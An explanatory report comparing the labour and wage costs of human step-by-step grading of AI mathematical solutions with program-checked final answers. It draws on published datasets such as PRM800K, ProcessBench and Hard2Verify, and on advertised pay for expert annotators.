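# What Human Step-by-Step Grading of AI Reasoning Costs Compared with Checking Final Answers

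## The two kinds of label and where their costs arise

A language model usually writes out its solution to a mathematics problem in steps and ends with an answer. Developers improve such models by training them on judgements of these solutions, called labels, of which there are two main kinds. A *final-answer label* records whether the solution's last answer matches a known reference answer. Each solution gets one such label, and a program can usually make the comparison. A *step label* marks a single step as correct or incorrect, and some schemes add "neutral" for steps that are valid but do not help. Researchers call training on final-answer labels outcome supervision and training on step labels process supervision. Step labels have a reputation for being expensive because they have mostly come from paid people with mathematical training, but how expensive they are depends a good deal on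 what they are compared with.

### A right answer from a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, 2022) includes several solutions in which a model made a mistake and still got the right answer. In one problem, the task is to find how many crates of bread Sam falls short of his weekly sales target of 120. He closes on Monday and Friday, and sells 20 crates over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. He sells 65 in total, so the answer is 55. Here is the model's solution, slightly condensed.

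| Step | The model's working | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start from 120 crates and take away 20, 15, 12 and 18 | Correct |
| 2 | 120 − 55 = 65 crates | Incorrect (first error) |
| 3 | Sam sold only 65 crates, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55 | Depends on the scheme |
| Final answer | 55 | Final-answer label: correct |

In step 2 the model added the sales up to 55, but they total 65. The subtraction then gave 65, which represented the shortfall, but in step 3 the model treated it as the number of crates sold. The two mistakes cancelled, so the final answer of 55 was correct. A program that compares 55 with the reference answer passes the solution, and training on that label rewards the wrong arithmetic along with the correct answer. Step labels identify the error in step 2.

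Step 3 is awkward to grade. Sam did sell 65 crates, and 120 − 65 is 55, but nothing the model had worked out supports the claim. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of ambiguity as the reason for asking graders to find only the earliest error. In this practice, called *first-error grading*, a person reads until the first wrong step, marks it and stops. Uesato and colleagues used a version in which graders marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct and everything from the mistake onward incorrect. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ended the task at the first bad step for most of their data and left the later steps unlabelled.

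Solutions like Sam's become more common as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions from twelve open models, and counted how many of those with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the routes to a lucky answer into six types. One covers numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, the correct result appears after confused working. A model can evidently have access to an answer it cannot derive. When they made a small model answer with no working, the right answer was among its 64 top candidates for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.

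### Reward models and the other labels

Developers can train a model directly on labels, or first train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the labels. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from final-answer labels and scores a solution by how likely it is to be right. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels and scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get one score for the solution, which is the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gave Sam's three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.06.

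One common use of these scores is *best-of-N*, in which a developer samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. The reward model also makes human grading go further, because people grade a training set once and the PRM can then score any number of new solutions. Scoring these costs only the computing, but the scores reflect whatever errors the PRM has learned.

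Each kind of label has a corresponding measure of performance. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems for which the final answer is wrong. *Trace error* is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Sam's solution counts toward trace error but not final-answer error. Measuring trace error requires human readers even when training used none. Uesato and colleagues had people grade 200 correct-answer solutions for each of ten models.

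Some tasks have no reference answer for a program to match, so a person may have to judge the solution as a whole. This judgement is a *human-judged outcome label*. It has the form of a final-answer label, but its cost is much closer to that of step grading. A *rollout label*, by contrast, is a step label that needs no human reader. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, a program counts how often it reaches the correct answer, and the count replaces a person's judgement of the step.

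### The cost of a human label

The full cost of a human-graded dataset follows from a short formula:

**Full cost = (S × h × w) ÷ k + F**

The total cost is S × h × w / k + F, where S is the number of graded solutions the developer wants to end up with, h is the hours of grading per solution (counting every person who reads it), w is the hourly wage, k is the share of the work that survives quality checks, and F is the fixed cost of recruiting, testing and training the graders. For example, grading 1,000 solutions at six minutes each and $30 an hour would cost $3,000 in wages if all the work were usable. If only three quarters of it survived quality checks, wages would rise to $4,000, and fixed costs of $2,000 would bring the total to $6,000, twice the amount given by multiplying S, h and w alone.

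Real projects lose work at about that rate. Uesato and colleagues removed 21% of their training annotations because some graders agreed too little with the others. OpenAI's team collected labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 75,000, after setting aside quality-control items and steps that graders could not finish. Benchmarks need cleaner labels than training sets and waste even more work. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to at least three experts, brought in up to two more when the three disagreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions, so they needed more than four readings for each solution they kept. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning that also uses first-error grading with three annotators, had a discard rate of about 15%.

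The fixed costs come mainly from finding people who can do the work. DeepMind's researchers tested 91 candidates on solutions for which three of the authors had already agreed on the first major mistake, and accepted 21. Lightman and colleagues gave every candidate 30 test questions and required at least 75% agreement with their own labels. They then continued to mix items with known labels into the work to catch graders whose quality fell.

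The formula assumes that money can buy a correct label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) disputes this for the hardest material, where it says steps become so difficult to check that graders start to reject valid reasoning they cannot follow. ProcessBench offers some support. Its annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they hesitated over olympiad problems so much that the researchers gave them reference solutions to work from. In the formula, harder problems raise h and w and lower k, which could approach zero at some level of difficulty.

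### One answer key, any number of solutions

If a developer samples a hundred solutions to Sam's problem, a program can grade all of them against the same reference answer, 55. GSM8K answers are integers, so the program only has to compare two strings. But the solutions will differ in their wording and mistakes, so a person grading the steps has to read each one. The human reading therefore grows with the number of solutions, while the number of reference answers grows only with the number of problems.

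Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, express this in symbols in an appendix on annotation cost. For N questions, with n sampled solutions to each and an average of m steps per solution, outcome supervision takes on the order of Nn judgements, or O(Nn), if every solution needs its own verdict. Process supervision takes m times as many, or O(Nnm). Their example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 900 questions and 100 solutions to each, they count 90,000 outcome annotations and 360,914 step annotations, or about four steps per solution.

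When each question has a single known answer, the outcome count drops to O(N). The step count becomes O(Nn(m−1) + N), because the reference answers can also be used to check the last step of every solution, which leaves m−1 steps to judge. On GSM8K, with 7,473 questions and 100 solutions to each, that gives 7,473 outcome annotations and 2,619,923 step annotations, or about 350 times as many. The ratio is n(m−1) + 1, so it depends partly on how many solutions are sampled per question. If Yu and colleagues had sampled ten instead of a hundred, it would have been about 36.

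These figures count judgements, almost none of which a person was paid to make. Rules generated the step labels for the Game of 24, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 generated those for GSM8K. The 90,000 outcome annotations for the Game of 24 involve no human work either, because a program can check that the equation is valid and uses each number once. The fourfold ratio makes most sense as a model of tasks in which a person must judge each outcome.

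Counting step labels overstates the graders' work, because a grader reads a solution once and labels many steps along the way. DeepMind's 1,560 usable graded solutions yielded 9,856 step labels, an average of more than six per solution.

Suppose a developer samples 100 ten-step solutions to each of 1,000 problems. Program-checked grading needs 1,000 reference answers, which often already exist because the problems came from a textbook or a competition. For human step grading, people must read 100,000 solutions and produce up to a million step labels (901,000 judgements by the OVM count, fewer if graders stop at the first error). At six minutes per solution, this takes 10,000 hours. If the developer then samples another 100 solutions per problem, the program can reuse the same reference answers, but graders must read another 100,000 solutions.

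Researchers limit human step-by-step grading when they can. Uesato and colleagues used 96 samples per problem to train their outcome reward model. For their process reward model, they had people grade only three samples per problem, and only on problems where the language model's most common answer was wrong.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Human step grading can cost hundreds of times as much as checking final answers only when a program does the checking. The program needs an answer key, so these ratios don't apply to work that lacks one, such as a proof.

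Without an answer key, a person has to judge whether the solution is correct, and most of the difference in work between the two kinds of label disappears. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging a solution without an easily checked answer amounts to looking for its first mistake. The grader reads until a mistake appears, or to the end if there is none. Both kinds of label require this reading, and a step label only requires the grader to also record where the mistake was. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work whole-solution verdicts can take. Over four weeks, 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Although the output was one label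 per proof, the judges had to follow the argument and justify their verdicts in writing, which is hard to distinguish from the work of step grading.

This equivalence holds for first-error grading but not for more elaborate schemes. In an early phase, OpenAI's graders rated several alternative versions of each step, and the team found the procedure cumbersome and much of the material repetitive. Graders must also agree on where an error is as well as whether one exists, which can reduce the share of work kept. Among the Omni-MATH solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three experts had named the same step for only 47.8% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80.1% agreement on the flawless ones. Some human judgements of whole responses also require little checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of judging which of two responses is better at $0.10 to $0.70, for between ten seconds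 and five minutes of work, which is a poor guide to the cost of verifying a proof.

Cost per label differs from the cost of improving a model, which is the price of a label multiplied by the number of labels needed. A step-graded solution carries more information than a bare verdict because it shows where the reasoning went wrong. Yu and colleagues, who favour outcome supervision, concede that process supervision might need only a small dataset where outcome supervision needs a considerably larger one. If one step-graded solution costs twenty times as much as a human-judged outcome label but improves the model as much as fifty of them, step grading is cheaper.

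That argument is much harder to win when a program checks the answers. Once the answer key exists, another final-answer label requires only the computing needed to sample and check another solution, so replacing fifty of them, or even several hundred, may save very little. Step grading is then worth paying for only if it reaches a level of performance that more final-answer labels would not. Whether it does may depend on how improvement is measured. A developer who cares only about final-answer error loses nothing when Sam's solution passes, but step grading gives a developer who wants low trace error information that the answer key can't supply.

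## How long people take to grade a solution

The cost of step labels depends mostly on how long grading takes, but few teams have published their grading times. The available times range from under five minutes for one competition problem to an average of two and a half hours, including review, for an olympiad-level solution. Much of this difference is due to harder mathematics. The rest depends on where graders may stop reading, what help they have, and how many other people check their work.

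### One timed record from OpenAI

OpenAI's PRM800K, the dataset of step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, records how long graders spent on each solution. In one example, the model wrote a 16-step solution to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The first two steps only set out a plan, and the grader rated both neutral. In the third, the model rewrote 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the grader marked the step incorrect. The grader also rated four alternative versions of the third step, one of which repeated the mistake, and then the task ended. The seven ratings took 4 minutes 38 seconds.

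That is about 40 seconds per rating, or a minute and a half for each of the three steps reached. A grader can almost immediately rate a sentence that states a plan, so most of the time presumably went to understanding the problem and grading the third step.

The time of 4 minutes 38 seconds comes from a single record, and OpenAI's description of the dataset doesn't give an average. The typical solution may well have taken longer, because PRM800K has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or 10.7 per solution, while this one has seven, and its mistake came early and took only a multiplication to confirm. At 4 minutes 38 seconds per solution, grading the whole collection would have taken about 7,850 hours, compared with 1,700 hours at one minute and nearly 17,000 at ten. The typical time can be calculated from the downloadable data, although the median would be safer than the mean if some graders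 left a task open while they did something else.

Lightman and colleagues showed graders the correct final answer, because it sometimes helps them sort out their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. The person grading the common-factor problem could therefore see from the start that the model's answer was wrong. Graders could give up on a problem that was taking too long, so the times for completed work leave out some of the hardest cases.

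### Olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Salesforce benchmark for testing automatic graders, gives a much fuller account of grading time. The researchers had three leading models of the time write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. They kept 200 of the solutions. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours.

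At 153 minutes each, 200 solutions come to 510 hours, which matches the team's own figure of more than 500. The solutions contained 1,860 steps, so each step took about 16 minutes of human work, or just under 10 without the review. Every solution went through three rounds of review, and the 63 minutes of review time must cover all three, because 63 minutes per round would have brought the total to 930 hours.

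The grading instructions help explain why a single step could take ten minutes. When a model used a theorem, the annotator had to check that the theorem's assumptions held and that the model had stated and applied it correctly. If a model wrote that a second case followed by a similar argument, the annotator had to work through the omitted argument to verify this. In one solution to a shortlisted olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as though it held in general. The annotators noted that two expressions can be equal at one point without being the same polynomial. A grader could read the faulty sentence in seconds but would probably miss the error without having followed the proof.

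The annotators also labelled every step instead of stopping at the first mistake. They marked a later step incorrect if it rested on an earlier mistake, even when its own working was valid, so after finding an error they had to trace which of the remaining steps depended on it. Errors tended to appear after the first few steps, and stopping at the first error would have spared the annotators some of this reading. The time saved is hard to estimate because they may have spent much of the 90 minutes understanding the problem and the official solution before judging any step.

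The annotators had official solutions, the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Even with this help, grading alone took about 19 times as long as the OpenAI record, and about six times as long per step reached.

The 13 judges in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues worked much faster, marking 5,062 whole proofs as correct or incorrect in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, so the project needed roughly 5,570 readings. If all 13 judges had worked 40-hour weeks, they would have had 2,080 hours, or 22 minutes per reading. The true average was probably lower, because some judges graded far fewer problems than others.

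The organisers designed the project for quick grading because they thought judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem. Judges could abstain when a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and the guidelines specified which omissions a correct proof could contain. After several hundred proofs, the organisers added summaries in which OpenAI's o4-mini model pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them considerably faster and more accurate. To check whether the summaries were swaying the judges, the organisers compared how often human verdicts agreed with o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

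Faster grading left some errors in the labels. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting that equal to the observed 90.4% gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake, and clearer instructions would not have prevented them. A developer training a reward model might reasonably accept one wrong label in twenty to get several times as many labels. A benchmark needs more accurate labels, because a wrong one would penalise a model for a correct judgement.

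### Screening, duplicates and discarded work

DeepMind's account of its grade-school data gives no grading times, but it shows how much grading was discarded. From 91 candidates, Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 graders who had each found the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. They then gave a fifth of the training problems to more than one grader and dropped the four graders whose agreement with the others fell below 75%. When they examined the disagreements, they found that these four had usually made the errors. Removing the four graders' work cut the dataset from 675 problems to 530.

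The original 675 problems had three solutions each, or 2,025 in total, and duplicate grading raised the number of readings to about 2,430. If every candidate graded four test solutions, screening added another 364 readings. The total comes to about 1.8 readings for each of the 1,560 graded solutions that were kept.

Measuring trace error took even more reading than producing the training data. Two people read each of the 200 solutions from each of the ten models, for about 4,000 readings in all.

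OpenAI used a similar share of its graders' work. The roughly 75,000 solutions and 800,000 labels used in training were about 74% of what the graders produced. In each of the ten rounds of the main phase, Lightman and colleagues mixed in 10 to 20 problems to check the graders' work, and the results also helped them prepare teaching material on common mistakes. The discarded quarter included these quality-control problems, whereas much of what DeepMind discarded was unreliable grading.

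Studies that grade whole proofs on a points scale also often have two experts grade the same solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded the same 108 solutions, discussed their disagreements and revised the grading protocol. More than 40% of the solutions in the study's two datasets received grades from two experts. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts each graded all 48 solutions from 0 to 7 with a written justification, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution. Dekoninck and colleagues used duplicate grading most heavily in their initial pilot, where four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs and around 35% went to two judges. The share across the whole project was about 10%.

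The table gives the approximate number of times people read each solution that a project kept. Screening tests are left out.

| Project | What graders produced | Readings per solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect, whole proof | About 1.1 |
| Lightman and colleagues | Step labels, mostly up to the first error | About 1.35 |
| *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* | 0–7 grade, whole proof | At least 1.4 |
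| Uesato and colleagues, training data | First major mistake | About 1.6 |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* | 0–7 grade, whole proof | 2, plus joint discussion |
| Pandit and colleagues | A label for every step | 1 grading and 3 reviews |
| ProcessBench | First error | More than 4 |

The two projects at the bottom are both benchmarks with labels for individual steps. Their counts are high at least as much because a benchmark needs accurate labels as because each step is labeled. A developer collecting training data would not need counts that high.

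### OpenAI's two collection phases

The labor in step grading depends partly on how the task is set up, as OpenAI found in the first phase of its project. Graders in that phase rated several alternatives for each step and could write a correct step if every alternative was wrong. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good step, or from a neutral one if there was no good one.

This procedure wasted time in two ways. The alternatives were often so alike that rating several of them added little to rating one. And because a mistake didn't end the task, solutions could run long. Lightman and colleagues describe some that got stuck in strings of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress, and others in which the model kept making mistakes that a person had to correct. With people correcting the model, 85% of first-phase solutions ended correctly. The phase produced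 about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final training set.

In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the task ended at the first incorrect step. In the common-factor problem, this meant the grader didn't have to grade 13 of the 16 steps. Graders still rated some alternatives, but only at the point where the solution had failed. The record for the common-factor problem includes four of these extra ratings.

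The researchers also changed which solutions people saw. For each problem they sampled many solutions, ranked them with their latest process reward model (PRM), and gave graders the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer. These solutions contained mistakes that the PRM had probably missed and could still learn from. As a result, only 13% of second-phase solutions reached the correct answer. Plausible mistakes presumably take longer to find than obvious ones, so a developer could not use even a true average of the PRM800K times to estimate how long a randomly chosen solution takes to grade.

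Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind also asked graders at first to rewrite the mistaken step, but the researchers struggled to explain the task precisely enough. Some graders stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model was using a different, valid method. The researchers also had no easy way to measure agreement between two rewrites, as they did with labels, and they trained their process reward model on labels alone.

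Rewriting makes more sense when the corrected solution is part of the product. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 485 tasks in which a model has to chain together tools such as web search and Python. Annotators marked the thought, the action and the action's input in each of the model's steps, and had to correct anything wrong before the model could continue. The team and three trusted annotators then reviewed every example, and repeated the process for examples where four strong models had all disagreed with the reference answer. This is a lot of work for 1,731 step labels, but it also gave the team a complete, human-checked path to the answer for each task.

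### Whether a verdict on the whole solution is quicker

Lightman and colleagues had graders stop at the first mistake, partly to compare step-by-step grades fairly with single verdicts. Under this rule, both give the same information about a correct solution, and the step-by-step grade of a flawed solution adds only the location of the first mistake. The team also expected both kinds of grading to take similar human labor, because a grader without an answer key has to look for the first mistake either way.

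This must be roughly right for correct solutions, because both graders have to read to the end. For flawed ones, it depends on whether a person can reject a solution without finding the mistake. Sometimes this is possible. In the common-factor problem, the model's final answer was 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger. Someone asked only for a verdict could have rejected the solution in seconds, with no answer key and without reading any of the 16 steps, while the step grader needed 4 minutes 38 seconds.

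Many numerical problems allow this kind of shortcut. A person can substitute a root back into its equation, try a formula on a small case, or notice that a probability is greater than one. Proofs allow fewer shortcuts, because the problem usually states the conclusion and the grader has only the argument to judge. The equal-labor claim is therefore weakest for problems with numerical answers, where a program can usually check the answer anyway. It is strongest for proofs, where a developer may have to choose between two kinds of human label.

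DeepMind's agreement figures give the claim some indirect support. On its training data, which mixed right and wrong answers, graders who remained after quality checks agreed 92% of the time about which step was the first wrong one. On solutions with correct final answers, pairs of graders agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was sound throughout. But most of these solutions were sound, so two people would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34 for these solutions. On the training data it was 0.915, though the researchers note that removing the least consistent graders had inflated it slightly.

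Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of mistake, since a wrong answer often comes from one clear error, while a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. So on grade-school problems, deciding whether a subtle flaw existed seems to have been harder than locating an obvious one, and graders asked only whether a solution was flawed would still have faced the harder task. Locating an error can also be difficult at olympiad level, where ProcessBench's experts often agreed that a solution was flawed but disagreed about which step was wrong.

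The times from the two olympiad projects, at most about 22 minutes for a whole-proof verdict and 90 minutes for a full set of step labels, are not directly comparable because the grading rules also differed. Annotators in the slower project graded every step, including those after the first mistake, and had to check arguments that the model had only hinted at. Judges in the faster project could overlook minor omissions and decline proofs that were too convoluted. Finding the first error might have taken little more than 22 minutes under the faster project's standards, while a verdict alone might have taken most of the 90 minutes under the stricter rules. A fair test would give two groups of graders the same solutions and standard of correctness, ask one group for verdicts and the other for first errors, and time both.

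### When judging the parts takes less time

*Calpric* (2020) compares the time needed to label parts of a text with the time needed to label the whole, although its crowd workers labelled website privacy policies rather than AI solutions. Labelling 20 short segments of a policy took 21 minutes, labelling a policy by paragraph took 46.5 minutes, and labelling the full document took 90 minutes. A full-document label cost four times as much as a segment label, and 5.2 times as much after the researchers discarded labels that failed their acceptance check. This increase implies that full-document labels passed the check only about three quarters as often as segment labels.

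Smaller units were therefore faster to label and gave more usable results, contrary to the usual complaint about step grading. This finding applies only partly to mathematics. A worker can usually decide whether a short passage of a privacy policy mentions location data without reading the passages before it. But the ninth step of a proof may use a definition from step two and an inequality from step six, so a grader who sees only that step can't tell whether it follows.

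Book summaries are a more extreme case. Wu and others (2021) trained a model to summarise whole books by combining summaries of smaller parts, with people supervising the individual summaries. Uesato and colleagues, who cite this work, judge that supervising only the finished summaries would have been prohibitively expensive. A person checking the summary of a 100,000-word novel has to know the novel, and reading it at 250 words a minute would take nearly seven hours for one label. In the same time, they could read more than 150 passages of 600 words, and with some extra time to read the summaries, they could judge a summary of each passage.

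A long proof that divides into lemmas is easier to split among graders than a short calculation. Each grader could check one lemma while taking the earlier ones as given, but only if the labelling rules allowed it. Under the rule that Pandit and colleagues used, a step that depends on an earlier mistake is itself incorrect, so a grader could not finish labelling a later lemma until someone had checked the ones before it.

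## What graders are paid and what a dataset costs

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI has published what it paid its graders, so any estimate of their datasets' cost must combine grading times with wages from other sources. On plausible assumptions, the wages for PRM800K came to a few hundred thousand dollars. A training set of the same size with olympiad-level problems would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million if it were graded as carefully as a benchmark.

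### What DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed

Uesato and colleagues don't report a pay rate, but DeepMind's policy required researchers to pay participants at least the living wage for their location, and the company's independent ethics committee approved the rates. The team used only one dataset because recruiting people who could judge the reasoning had a large up-front cost.

Grading wages were probably a small part of that cost. Screening, training data, validation and measuring trace error took about 7,100 readings in all. Even at 4 minutes 38 seconds per reading, the only recorded time for OpenAI's harder problems, that comes to 550 hours, or about $14,000 at $25 an hour. Much of the rest was presumably the researchers' time spent writing instructions, testing candidates and settling disagreements. A project needs most of that work whether it grades a thousand solutions or a hundred thousand.

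Lightman (2023), lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, said in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that OpenAI's graders were mostly PhD students. The researchers and OpenAI's human-data staff spent a long time working out how to recruit, and eventually found mathematics and physics students who wanted work like a teaching assistantship at slightly higher pay. Lightman gave no hourly rate or total cost, but called a million labels "very expensive" and said the team had only one attempt at the process with GPT-4.

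Lightman also said that the cost of human data grows linearly, which means the millionth label costs about as much as the first. When an audience member asked about proofs, Lightman replied that step grading suits them because it doesn't require a final answer to check. But graders who can judge International Mathematical Olympiad solutions are hard to find, and Lightman expected them to be expensive.

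### Advertised rates for expert graders

By 2025 and 2026, companies that recruit experts for AI laboratories were advertising their pay rates. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires contractors to write and grade training material. Its job posting *Mathematicians*, from about late 2025, is the closest match to step grading and offered $53 to $74 an hour. The duties included analysing a model's reasoning steps to find logical weaknesses, and contractors had to commit 20 to 30 hours a week.

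Two similar Mercor postings offered slightly more. *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* offered $60 to $85 an hour, and *PhD Mathematician and Data Specialist* offered $60 to $80 for four to six tasks a week. Location made a larger difference than seniority. Mercor advertised $20 to $30 an hour for mathematics labelling in India by PhD holders, doctoral candidates and exceptional master's graduates.

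Rates also differ between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the companies' own job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. Company medians ranged from $37 at Invisible to $114 at AfterQuery, with Handshake AI at $75, micro1 at $90 and Alignerr at $100. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) puts the median for all types of AI training work in all countries at $50. Some of the difference must come from location, since only the $90 figure is limited to jobs open to US residents.

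Doctors can earn more than mathematicians. In January 2026, Mercor listed emergency physicians at $100 to $200 an hour and experienced software engineers at $70 to $110. On the rate card, medians for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. Surge AI's median was $300 for a broader category that combines law, medicine and finance. If a solution in medicine took as long to check as one in mathematics, the higher hourly rate could double the cost.

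Advertised rates help companies attract applicants, so they may be higher than typical pay. Mercor's stated averages are at least consistent with its postings. The company claimed an average of $86 an hour in January 2026 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*) and gave an average contracted rate of $90 that November.

Most contractors seem to work few hours at these rates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. A large grading project would therefore need far more people than if everyone worked full time.

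### What the laboratory pays

A laboratory pays more than the graders' wage when it hires them through a company like Mercor. The research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, a $90 wage costs the laboratory about $129 to $150. The estimate covers all of Mercor's business, so the margin on a mathematics project could differ.

Mercor's margin covers its operating costs as well as its profit. Those costs presumably include recruiting and testing contractors, which the full-cost formula includes separately as F, so adding the full margin and all of F would count some costs twice. A laboratory that recruits directly avoids the margin but has to pay its own staff to find and test people.

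The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, which OpenAI used to improve its models. One question asked for ways to test how variations in non-coding DNA affect gene activity. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost around $200 in wages.

### Studies that publish both pay and time

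Some academic papers report both the hourly wage and the minutes per item, so readers can calculate the cost of a human judgement. In *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), students judged whether documents helped to answer expert-level questions. They earned a base rate of $7 an hour, which the researchers set to compete with teaching-assistant pay at the students' universities. Each question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 minutes to validate. If validators earned the same rate, the cost was $1.63 per question.

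Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) paid undergraduates $5 an hour to check that the simulated student questions in *SafeTutors* were scientifically sound and realistic. The undergraduates took 2.5 minutes for a single question and 6 minutes for a conversation. The researchers paid $10 an hour to science and engineering graduates from the crowd-work platform Prolific, and $15 to doctoral students with teaching experience.

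*From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate narratives in text, gives an effective wage of €18.30 an hour. Each of four students received €912.60 for 488 documents expected to take 4 minutes each and 104 expected to take 10 minutes each, or about 50 hours of work. The hourly figure depends on those expected times. If the work had taken 60 hours, the same payment would have come to €15.21 an hour, the standard rate for a student assistant with a bachelor's degree.

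The table compares these costs with estimates for the two mathematics datasets.

| Work | Hourly wage | Minutes per item | Wages per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues, undergraduates | $5 | 2.5 or 6 | $0.21 or $0.50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $7 | 14, with validation | $1.63 |
| *From Variance to Invariance* | €18.30 | 4 or 10 | €1.22 or €3.05 |
| PRM800K, estimated | $25 to $50 | 4.6 | $1.93 to $3.86 |
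| Hard2Verify, estimated | $50 to $100 | 153, with review | $128 to $255 |

The PRM800K estimate is close to the cost of ordinary academic annotation, even though the work required mathematical training. The Hard2Verify estimate is far higher, but in line with the $200 per answer in the project The Information describes. Its wage range is an assumption, because Pandit and colleagues don't report what the 52 annotators were paid, only that a company called Turing supplied them.

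### An estimate for PRM800K

At the one recorded time of 4 minutes 38 seconds per solution, grading all of PRM800K would have taken about 7,850 hours. Lightman's comparison with teaching assistants doesn't specify a wage. Assuming a low wage of $25 an hour and a high wage of $50, the total would be between about $196,000 and $393,000.

The total is proportional to the grading time, so the table also covers average times of one minute and ten minutes. The last column uses the December 2026 median for mathematics and science work, which is a better guide to the cost of repeating the project than to what OpenAI paid.

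| Average time per solution | Total hours | At $25 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,700 | $42,000 | $85,000 | $152,000 |
| 4 minutes 38 seconds | 7,850 | $196,000 | $393,000 | $707,000 |
| 10 minutes | 16,900 | $423,000 | $847,000 | $1.5 million |

These totals already include the quarter of the work that OpenAI did not use for training. Based on the recorded time, each of the roughly 75,000 usable solutions cost $2.60 to $5.20 in wages, and each of the 1,085,590 labels cost 18 to 36 cents.

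The totals leave out recruitment, the staff who ran the project and any payment to an outside supplier. At Mercor's estimated margin, $393,000 in wages would mean a bill of $560,000 to $655,000. Lightman called the labels very expensive, which might also mean that the average solution took longer than the recorded one. But a few hundred thousand dollars could seem very expensive to a team that had a free alternative. As Lightman pointed out, the MATH problems came with answers, so the team could produce final-answer labels without collecting human data.

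### The cost of writing an answer key

Final-answer labels need no human work once someone has written the answers. Surge AI's workers wrote the answers for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that the company built for OpenAI. One worker wrote each problem and its solution, two others solved it independently, and the team rechecked the problem if either got a different answer. Surge favoured people with degrees in mathematics or related subjects, and a qualified worker reviewed each newcomer's first five problems.

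Surge doesn't report how long the work took or what it paid. If the three workers together spent half an hour on each problem, the answer key took 4,250 hours and cost about $106,000 at $25 an hour. That would be more than half the low estimate for PRM800K, so a new answer key can be expensive.

But a developer pays for the answer key only once, while the cost of step grading grows with every new solution. Even at one minute per solution, grading the steps of 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem would take about 14,000 hours and cost $354,000 at the same wage.

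### The same number of solutions at olympiad level

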